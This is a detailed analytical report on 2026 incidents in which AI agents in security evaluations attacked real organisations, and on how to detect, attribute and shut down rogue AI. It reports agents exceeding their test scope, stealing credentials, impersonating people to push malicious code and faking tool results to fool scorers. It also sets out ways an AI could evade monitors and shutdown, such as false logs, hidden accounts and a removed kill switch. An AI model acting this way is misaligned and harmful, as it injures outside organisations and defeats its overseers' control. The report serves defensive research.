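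Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, but the alert never received the priority it should have had, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later and fuller account. The training site TryHackMe adds that the alert did not trigger the on-call team. The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, almost 58 hours after the server first disclosed credentials. Responders would have had to act before Sunday morning to keep the agents from gaining administrator-level access.

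Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes changes meant to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. During its investigation, the company first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Other organisations could prepare for this problem with little effort by choosing and testing such a model in advance.

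### Two investigations of one attack

When Hugging Face published that disclosure, it knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still active. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store. Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained control of the machine running their container. One agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model. These agents found keys and code that the earlier attackers had left in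 the store, and used them to regain administrator rights.

At this stage OpenAI was investigating what looked like an internal problem. Its responders traced the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping stolen material. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators had seen an attacker take them.

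Each credential of this kind is unique, so if one investigator finds it on a suspect's system and another has already revoked it after a break-in, they are probably working on the same case. The match was not proof by itself, because more than one attacker can steal a leaked credential. But Hugging Face had also found the internet address of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account in its own evidence, and together these made coincidence very unlikely.

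In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls this exchange a favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking the victim, Hugging Face, for a routine favour. Hugging Face had not known whose agents were behind the break-in, and OpenAI had not known whom its misbehaving agents had attacked. The two companies might have made the connection three days sooner if they had compared technical traces when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July.

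OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, but the shutdown took longer:

- On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the research sandboxes off from the store.
- By 23 July, staff had reported all work involving the research model's family as shut down, and had locked away the weights.
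- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of other models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because the version received little traffic.

OpenAI's search for every copy took ten days from the alert, even though the company owned the systems, employed the people who ran them and wanted the search to succeed. Gruetzemacher's neutralisation stage involves the same search on machines that belong to other people, some of whom won't respond when contacted.

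### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. From 25 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions that the test did not allow for against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

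The most serious actions came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

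On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled staff access to its most capable models.

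That hour is the shortest response time in any of the three disclosures. It helped that the people reading the logs understood the test and stopped everything before they knew how far the problem went. Detection was much slower, since the agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI concedes that nobody was watching the tests as they ran, and that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

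The maintainer's refusal did more to prevent harm than the alert did. AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance. Many open-source projects rely on a few people with little time, so another maintainer might be easier to persuade.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic had received no alert and went looking for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It saw worrying signs that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

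The cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry's automatic security checks removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped.

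Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face had detected its own intruder. The two unnoticed cases show the risk of relying on victims to detect and report intrusions. An agent that guesses a weak password and then leaves may go unnoticed or look like any other minor intrusion.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reports a fourth incident that the first review missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic held a full record of the attack but did not recognise it for roughly seven months, until staff came across the records in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing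 else as serious.

The later assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept stating that the internet they were using was simulated. It now believes that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that the models were reckless. When Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

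One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account of its actions against what it did.

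### The three cases side by side

In the table, "first harmful act" means the first action against an outside person or organisation, and "recognition" means when staff understood that their own agents were responsible. The OpenAI column covers the July attack but not the use of leaked credentials in May.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First harmful act | 9 July; 11 July for the break-in at Hugging Face | 25 July | January; April for the first three incidents found |
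| First alert | 27 June | 28 July | None |
| Recognition | 20 July | 28 July | 24 July; August for the January incident |
| Halt | Tests from 19 July; last model version on 29 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | 23 July, long after the January and April attacks |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face saw the attack; OpenAI's security staff found the agents | AISI's security team | Anthropic's reviewers |
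| What limited the damage | Hugging Face cut access; many runs had already ended | A maintainer refused the code; a member of the public isolated it | A registry removed the package; one model stopped by itself |

The alerts came from ordinary security tools that detect odd network traffic and account activity, which is encouraging because thousands of organisations already have such tools. But most of the alerts came late, and OpenAI's early one did little good because staff let the test continue. The first lasting halt came 22 days after that alert. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also calculates that its newer monitoring, which checks the models' reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

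Luck helped limit the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut them off, and they do not know why. The agents also held back in some ways. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026). Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Luck may also explain why the Claude model stopped by itself, since it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's re-runs started from points in the same record.

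OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July did more good than any of the monitoring tools, because it led Anthropic to halt its own tests two days later and find attacks that nobody had suspected. However, AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions four days after the disclosure, in tests that still had open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI admits that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved. Song and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that developers share records of serious incidents, and the two reactions suggest that this works when someone at the receiving organisation is responsible for acting on them.

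### How far the evidence reaches

All of these agents ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that the filters on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a normal customer's agent will attack somebody. They are more relevant to the problem this literature addresses, because stolen or public weights come without such filters.

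A bigger limitation is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Wijk and colleagues do report that OpenAI's agents joined in the attack even though they recognised it was out of scope, and that about 7% of the records examined contained tool results that agents had faked. But the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. They also crashed a service that staff depended on and wrote down their plans in plain view. A system trying to survive would have had good reason to avoid both, and might have used the monitoring tool's stolen credentials to stop the tool detecting its activity. Such a system would probably take longer to detect than these agents did.

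The response times also depended on favourable conditions. Each operator could shut its agents down itself or telephone someone who could, and none needed a court order or a foreign government's consent. Each also wanted to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. In most of the scenarios that Vermeer and Gruetzemacher plan for, at least one of these conditions fails.

The timelines also come largely from the organisations whose conduct is in question. The METR and Redwood researchers confirmed much of what the agents did, including that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. But the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Nobody outside OpenAI has therefore checked why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Anthropic has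 since given METR wide access to investigate its four incidents, and AISI also plans a review by METR.

Three disclosures are too few to support a rate. Anthropic's first review found harmful behaviour in six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found it in one run in 12. Much of the gap may come from the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had granted internet access deliberately, whereas in Anthropic's tests it was a mistake. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects smaller cases from three sources, including 18 from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents. METR chose the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, so they can't be used to estimate a rate either.

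Selection also affects the response times, because an incident enters this record only if somebody noticed it and chose to publish it. The slowest detections are therefore missing. Anthropic found its January case because it had kept the transcripts and happened to look at them again, which an operator without logs could not have done.

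## Detecting a rogue AI and establishing what it is

The organisations behind the 2026 incidents could search their own records once they knew something was wrong. But when a rogue AI has left its developer's machines, the evidence is scattered among cloud companies, network operators and the organisations it attacks, and possibly none of them has enough to recognise it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

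Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) have done the most detailed work on the problem, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They write mainly about agents that people send to break into computers, but a rogue AI doing the same thing would leave similar traces. They cite modelling by Lohn in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who fails has to try again, and each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 attempts and defenders have an independent 2% chance of noticing each one. The intruder then gets through unnoticed 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If the chance of noticing each attempt rises to 10%, that figure drops to 12%.

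### The developer's records

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt and every action the model requests, which is far more than anyone else can see. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Anthropic published no evidence for the attribution and did not explain how it measured the agents' share.

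Anthropic could see so much of the campaign because the attackers relied on one company's agent. Attackers can limit what any one company sees by splitting the work between different companies' models. Jones and colleagues, whom Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, divided the writing of malicious code between two models and succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. Attackers have already combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government. Each company then holds only part of the record, and that part may look harmless.

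A developer would be unable to observe an escaped copy of its closed model, just as it cannot observe a model with public weights running on private hardware, so its best chance of detection comes before or during the escape. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest planting files that look like model weights and trigger an alert when anything reads or moves them.

In 2025, Google found a malicious program called PROMPTFLUX that can ask Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code every hour. This makes the program harder for antivirus tools to recognise, but it leaves a record of requests at Google. A weak rogue system without a copy of its own weights would have to keep calling a hosted model in the same way, and the host could cut it off.

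### Cloud companies and chip tracking

An escaped model needs hardware, and renting is the easiest way to get a lot of it. A cloud company knows who opened an account, how the customer pays and how heavily the machines are used, though it doesn't normally inspect what customers run. Many proposals therefore rely on "know your customer" checks like those at banks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes validating customer information as a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one that no technical fix will settle.

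One reason is that an intruder can use someone else's account or credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and sign-up checks would have approved the real owner. Monitoring for unusual use looks more promising, for example when a small shop's account suddenly starts running dozens of AI chips. But many honest customers do the same, and a patient system could spread its work over many accounts.

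Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to monitor shipments of AI chips, keep inventories of them and add features that report a chip's location, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and hostile states. These measures could help responders find a hidden data centre, but they would not reveal a rogue AI on rented machines in an ordinary data centre, because they don't show what a chip is doing. Song and colleagues want researchers to develop chip mechanisms that would tell data centre owners who is running what, which would address more of the problem.

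### Network traffic

Network operators and company security teams see which machines communicate, when and how much. Many of their tools look for signatures, such as an address or a fragment of code from an earlier attack. Others model normal activity and flag departures from it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to weaken both methods, because an agent can write new code for each target, keep its activity below the level that triggers an alert, and use the same tools as a company's own agents.

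However, agents do have habits that can help identify them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who could tell which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website records. Two other groups distinguished the software frameworks around such agents by their network and browser characteristics. All three groups studied agents that were doing harmless tasks and had no reason to hide.

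Some commercial agents already hide that they are AI. Of 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined in 2026, six tried to pass as human visitors, for example by imitating the Chrome browser. A website that treated every disguised agent as hostile would therefore block many ordinary customers.

### The organisations under attack

The target of an attack sees it most directly, but usually gets more alerts than it can review. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed, according to a study by Tariq and colleagues that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite. In some organisations, up to 99% of alerts are false. Hugging Face made a fairly ordinary mistake in July when it failed to give its own alert the right priority.

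AI can take over some of this work. In one controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45–61% faster and more accurately. In a simulated exercise by Mohsin and colleagues, an AI assistant that had learned from two years of incident data cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts people had to review. But nobody in either test tried to fool the assistant in the way a capable rogue AI might. An attacker can plant instructions in the text the assistant reads. If the assistant wrongly marks an intrusion as harmless, that may be worse than leaving the alert unread, because people will stop looking.

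Detection is harder in power stations and factories. The same alarm can mean a cyberattack, a broken pump or normal variation, and few sites employ people who understand both the computers and the machinery. Only 26% of practitioners in a 2025 survey considered themselves highly effective at detecting threats to industrial control systems.

An agent may also do harm without breaching security. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes this point about the AISI tests, where the agents could do more than their operators intended. Security tools that look for a breach will find little in such cases. To detect the harm, someone has to write down each agent's purpose and compare its actions with it.

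### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Almost any contact with one is therefore suspicious, so its alerts are far more reliable than most.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses, with hidden messages telling any language model to enter a particular command. Ordinary attack programs cannot understand the message, and a person takes several seconds to read it and type the command, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds. In about three months the servers recorded 8.1 million attempted attacks, of which eight may have come from AI agents.

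Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public results page, listed 16.6 million attempts by December 2025. In 14 of them the attacker followed the hidden instructions, and in three of those it also responded at machine speed. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so there may have been even fewer attackers. The low count is weak evidence that AI attackers were rare, because the servers looked like low-value targets and developers increasingly train models to ignore planted instructions. An agent that ignored them would count as an ordinary bot.

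Pasquini and colleagues got round this resistance by making the agent reveal information about itself to get access. One of their decoys offers passwords and keys for a set of substations, but releases them only after the agent has named the AI model it runs on and written some routine paperwork, such as a risk assessment. Many of the names agents give are false. Thirteen of the 15 models in the study gave the name of the same retired Claude model at least once. The researchers therefore use the first plausible name that is not on a list of common fakes. If there is none, they compare the agent's writing with samples from known models.

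This method identified the right model in 90–92% of runs on two decoys. A different decoy identifies the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. It displays passwords that some harnesses hide from the model, and leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out. It identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

The most important test for identifying a rogue AI is one in which the agent lies about its name. The researchers told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method also fell to 8% because it accepts any plausible name, so a defender who expects deception should ignore the name. Across the full set of 15 models, writing style identified the correct model only about half the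 time. A model that the researchers had no samples from would get the label of whichever known model it most resembled.

Their agents had also been told to attack the decoy. A rogue AI could choose its targets and might recognise a fake. Pasquini and colleagues mention an AI hacking tool that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and in 19% when it did not. The survey *SoK* (2025) also concludes that attackers using language models could recognise decoys automatically. However, all 120 professional hackers in an earlier experiment interacted with decoys, even when the experimenters had warned them that the network contained some.

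Decoys work best near things a rogue AI would need. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest imitating AI chip clusters, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and think these decoys could provide one of the few early warnings of an AI that supports itself. They seem inexpensive for cloud companies to try, and some already run decoys. Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate customers' systems.

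### Identifiers and provenance records

Several groups have proposed that legitimate agents carry an identifier, so that a website or company receiving a request knows which agent sent it. In Mittelsteadt and colleagues' version, the recipient can check the identifier cryptographically against a registry, which can also revoke it. The identifier comes with information about the agent, such as its underlying model, its permissions, who is responsible for it and which agent launched it.

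In one hypothetical case, a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer starts asking for a patient's old records. The agent's description covers only claims, so the insurer can block it, warn other insurers and call the hospital, whose staff discover that somebody has hijacked the agent.

A rogue AI would have good reason to discard such an identifier, which would lead investigators to the developer and make the AI easy to block. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents running on an attacker's own model would have no identifier. A rogue AI could also steal an identifier, keep switching between several, or work through an ordinary web browser, where a site may be unable to tell it from a person.

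Identifiers would still help defenders set aside most of the honest traffic and examine the rest more closely. That works only if a large share of agents carry them, and several incompatible systems are still competing. Cloudflare's system identifies the organisation running an agent but not the individual agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose starting with banking and healthcare, where regulators could require identifiers under existing rules.

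Provenance records show where something came from, and some kinds do not need the agent's cooperation. Monitoring software on a company's machines can record which program opened which file and which connection it then made. Investigators can trace these records back to the point of entry, provided the intruder has not altered them. Watermarks in AI-written text might also identify the company whose model produced it. However, text watermarks such as Google's SynthID-Text are added during text generation, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

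### Ten rogue agents among ten million

All these methods have to find something very rare. Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that 10 million agents are running and ten of them are rogue. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, which would be excellent by today's standards.

The detector flags 9.5 rogue agents on average (10 × 0.95). It also flags about 10,000 innocent ones (9,999,990 × 0.001). Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of all agents correctly. If it repeated the check daily and its errors were independent each time, it would produce about 10,000 more false alarms every day.

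Now suppose a second check with the same error rates examines only the flagged agents. It again flags about nine of the rogue agents and about ten of the innocent ones, so nearly half the remaining flags are correct. A team could investigate these roughly 19 agents in a day.

That improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. For example, companies use agents to test their security, and those agents scan networks and try stolen passwords as an attacker would. If agents like these caused 1,000 of the false alarms and both checks wrongly flagged them, more than 99% of the remaining flags would be wrong.

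| | Rogue agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks | about 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| Two checks, with 1,000 innocent agents that fool both | about 9 | about 1,010 | 0.9% |

The best second check therefore uses a different kind of evidence from the first. If the first detector watches network traffic, the second might look at payment records or ask the registered owner what the agent is supposed to be doing. Identifiers could also reduce false alarms. If 90% of innocent agents carried a valid identifier and defenders checked only agents without one, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 1,000, though any rogue agent with a stolen identifier would escape the check. Using contact with a decoy as the check would leave hardly any false alarms, but most rogue agents might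 never touch a decoy.

A single flag can still justify a mild response, such as asking an owner to confirm an agent's purpose. This takes little effort, so it makes sense even when the flag is probably wrong. Cutting power to a data centre on the same evidence would nearly always harm innocent customers without stopping a rogue AI.

### Rogue AI, criminal or state

After confirming that an attack is real and that an AI is carrying it out, investigators still have to find out whether a person is controlling the AI, which is very likely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers increasingly using AI in late 2025 to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. The 2026 incidents add another likely explanation, an agent whose operator has not yet noticed what it is doing.

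The explanations call for different responses, as the table shows.

| Who is behind the attack | Evidence pointing that way | Who can stop it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator who hasn't noticed | The operator's logs match traces at the victim | The operator, quickly | Contact developers and share the traces |
| A criminal | Ransom demands, payments, pauses while a person decides | The criminal, or police who seize the controls | Seize accounts and make arrests |
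| A state | Targets that serve its interests, links to its earlier attacks | That state's government | Defence, plus diplomacy, sanctions or retaliation |
| A rogue AI | No operator found, effort spent on getting hardware and making copies | Only third parties, such as hosting companies | Find and cut off everything it runs on |

Confusing a rogue AI with a foreign attack could do great harm. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign attack might retaliate against an innocent country while the AI kept spreading. If it instead blamed a rogue AI for a foreign attack, it might shut down its own networks, which could be what the attacker wanted.

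The evidence that an AI is rogue is mostly the failure to find a person controlling it, but a careful criminal would also be hard to find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest checking whether the agent stops at important decisions, which may mean it is waiting for someone's approval. Some decoys are also designed to extract the agent's instructions, which might reveal what its operator wanted. But a rogue AI could fake these pauses or invent an operator, and a person could leave an agent to run for weeks without intervening. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem.

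Identifying the model is of more limited help, because it mainly lets investigators work out which developer to contact. If the attacker runs on a closed model, the developer can search its own logs and may be able to switch the agent off. If the logs show no matching activity, a copy of the model may have escaped. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot switch the agent off, and anyone could be operating it. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified both the model and the harness in one campaign, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

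A government could also exploit uncertainty by carrying out an attack and blaming a rogue AI. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail, because an aggressor holds back only if it expects to be caught.

Responders can revoke stolen passwords, isolate infected machines and save logs before they know who or what is behind the attack, because these steps are sensible in every case. They need more certainty for the measures in the table that do serious harm if the diagnosis is wrong, such as retaliation or a wide shutdown. They should share technical traces with every major AI developer early, because this takes little time or money and can confirm or rule out the easiest case to fix.

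### Getting the signal to a government

Most of these signals start inside private companies. Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report some of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and imposes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The trade outlet The Paypers reported in November 2026 that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, from 2028.

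A 15-day reporting deadline is too slow for anything that copies itself, and even 72 hours is longer than OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. SB 53, as signed in 2025, shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law might not have required anyone to report it to California.

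The duty in California begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and in Anthropic's January case discovery took months. The laws also cover only developers, so they place no duty on a cloud company that notices a customer behaving strangely, or on somebody running a model with public weights.

Outside assessors could notice things that a company has missed or would rather not report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

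METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in a separate assessment of that speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The comparison with bank examiners overstates assessors' power, because examiners work for a regulator that can give orders. METR can publish its concerns, but neither announcement gives an assessor the power to stop a model or a direct line to an emergency service.

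Companies also need to warn each other. Mittelsteadt and colleagues find that AI companies' public alerts often come late and leave out details such as the model version or the technical signs that other defenders could search for. They propose a common format for alerts and an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers could share what they see. If an attacker split an attack between several companies' models, the exchange could connect the parts, which no single company can do.

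### Privacy and surveillance

Better detection means companies keep more records of what people do with AI. Prompts can contain medical questions, business plans or political opinions. Even an agent's identifier could reveal which companies work together or what a customer has authorised the agent to buy. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, but investigators want logs that go back months, as Anthropic's did.

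The base-rate example strengthens this objection, because a system that raises 10,000 false alarms for every nine or ten real ones exposes thousands of innocent people to investigation. A government could also use the same records to look for dissidents, and a central registry of agents would attract hackers.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that technical methods can reduce the exposure. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove that it has permission to make a payment without revealing who gave that permission. Another method lets an analyst see that the same agent appears in several incident reports without learning which organisations filed them. Companies can also limit how long they keep records and what they use them for. These methods add cost and complexity, and few organisations use them yet.

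Such safeguards protect better against leaks than against a government that later changes the rules. The identification requirement could also spread from agents to people. If a website can't distinguish an agent in a browser from a human visitor, the simplest way to enforce the rule is to make everybody prove who they are. Limiting the requirement to agents that connect directly to banks, hospitals and similar services would avoid much of the pressure to identify everyone, though it would leave browser-based agents unidentified.

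The methods differ greatly in how much they intrude on privacy. Decoys collect almost nothing about innocent people, because they rarely touch them. Chip tracking follows hardware, and sharing the traces of a known attack requires no general monitoring of customers. These measures are much easier to justify now than routinely reading private prompts or checking every internet user's identity, which would need far better evidence that they catch rogue systems.

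## Shutting down a system whose location is known

Once investigators have traced a rogue AI to a particular building, they can try to stop it by having the electricity to its computers turned off. Colgan and colleagues examined how such a shutdown would work in the United States. They list six possible responses in order of escalation, from monitoring the system to cutting its building off from the power grid, and find that every one can fail. They focus on the sites where models run for users, not the sites where developers train them. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the sites they study are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

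In their example, a mid-sized firm uses an agent for commercial cyber operations. The firm licensed a leading developer's closed model, trained it further, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

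### Monitoring, credentials and the model

The developer and the firm that deploys the agent are responsible for monitoring, the first rung. Monitoring fails if the agent hides what it is doing or if nobody is watching carefully. In the example, the agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Monitors can also miss attacks when nobody has tampered with the logs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them.

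On the second rung, the developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the agent from the network and revokes its credentials. This fails if the agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about. The agent in the example creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. In July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's own systems. In the example, the accounts could be spread across hundreds of victims.

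The third rung is for the developer to shut down the model. Most customers of a closed model use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can cut them off. In the example, the licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. A developer could require a remote off-switch in such licences. The firm might refuse, because its business would then depend on the developer's goodwill. An agent that controlled its own machine might also be able to remove the switch.

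### The building and its network connections

At the fourth rung, the data centre's operator can switch off the machines. This is the most promising step in the example because one company could do it within minutes, and the company's other tenants would lose nothing if it could isolate the right machines.

But the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. In the example, the operator would see a paying customer with a verified account and clean logs, and might expect a lawsuit for disconnecting that customer by mistake. A court order could settle the matter, but not quickly. A lease clause allowing immediate disconnection after a credible warning would remove some of the hesitation without any new law.

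On the fifth rung, the authorities compel others to cut the building's network connections. Those compelled include the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, the internet exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator. Disconnection would stop the agent in the example from reaching its victims and, unlike a power cut, would preserve the evidence in the computers' memory. However, responders have to reach many private companies, and a single missed path leaves the agent online. If there were ten paths and responders had an independent 95% chance of closing each one in time, they would have about a 60% chance of closing all ten. Colgan and colleagues find the legal powers for this step ill-suited, untested or both.

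They give four reasons why responders might reach this point without having succeeded. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The agent may have turned the system's credentials and monitoring against its operators. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI could cause any of these problems by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people involved, so it would try to cause all four at once.

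Any estimate of how safe a ladder is depends on whether its rungs fail independently. If five rungs each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 3,000 cases. If one adversary causes the failures, the chance that all five fail could be far closer to 20%. Extra rungs add much more protection when they depend on different people and equipment.

### Cutting grid power

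Only the last step involves the electricity grid. A utility, grid operator or government disconnects the site, which Colgan and colleagues call the least precise and most costly option. They identify five ways such an order could fail. Some are practical, such as the difficulty of finding where an agent is physically running, and others are legal and institutional. The agent may also have access to computers outside US jurisdiction.

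On-site backup power is the best documented of these problems. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres, has had at least three such events. PJM, the region's grid operator, reports that data centres there suddenly transferred about 1,500 MW of demand to backup power on 10 July 2024, and about the same on 17 February 2025. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the largest transfer, on 22 July 2026, when a fault on one transmission line led data centres to move about 3,800 MW, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

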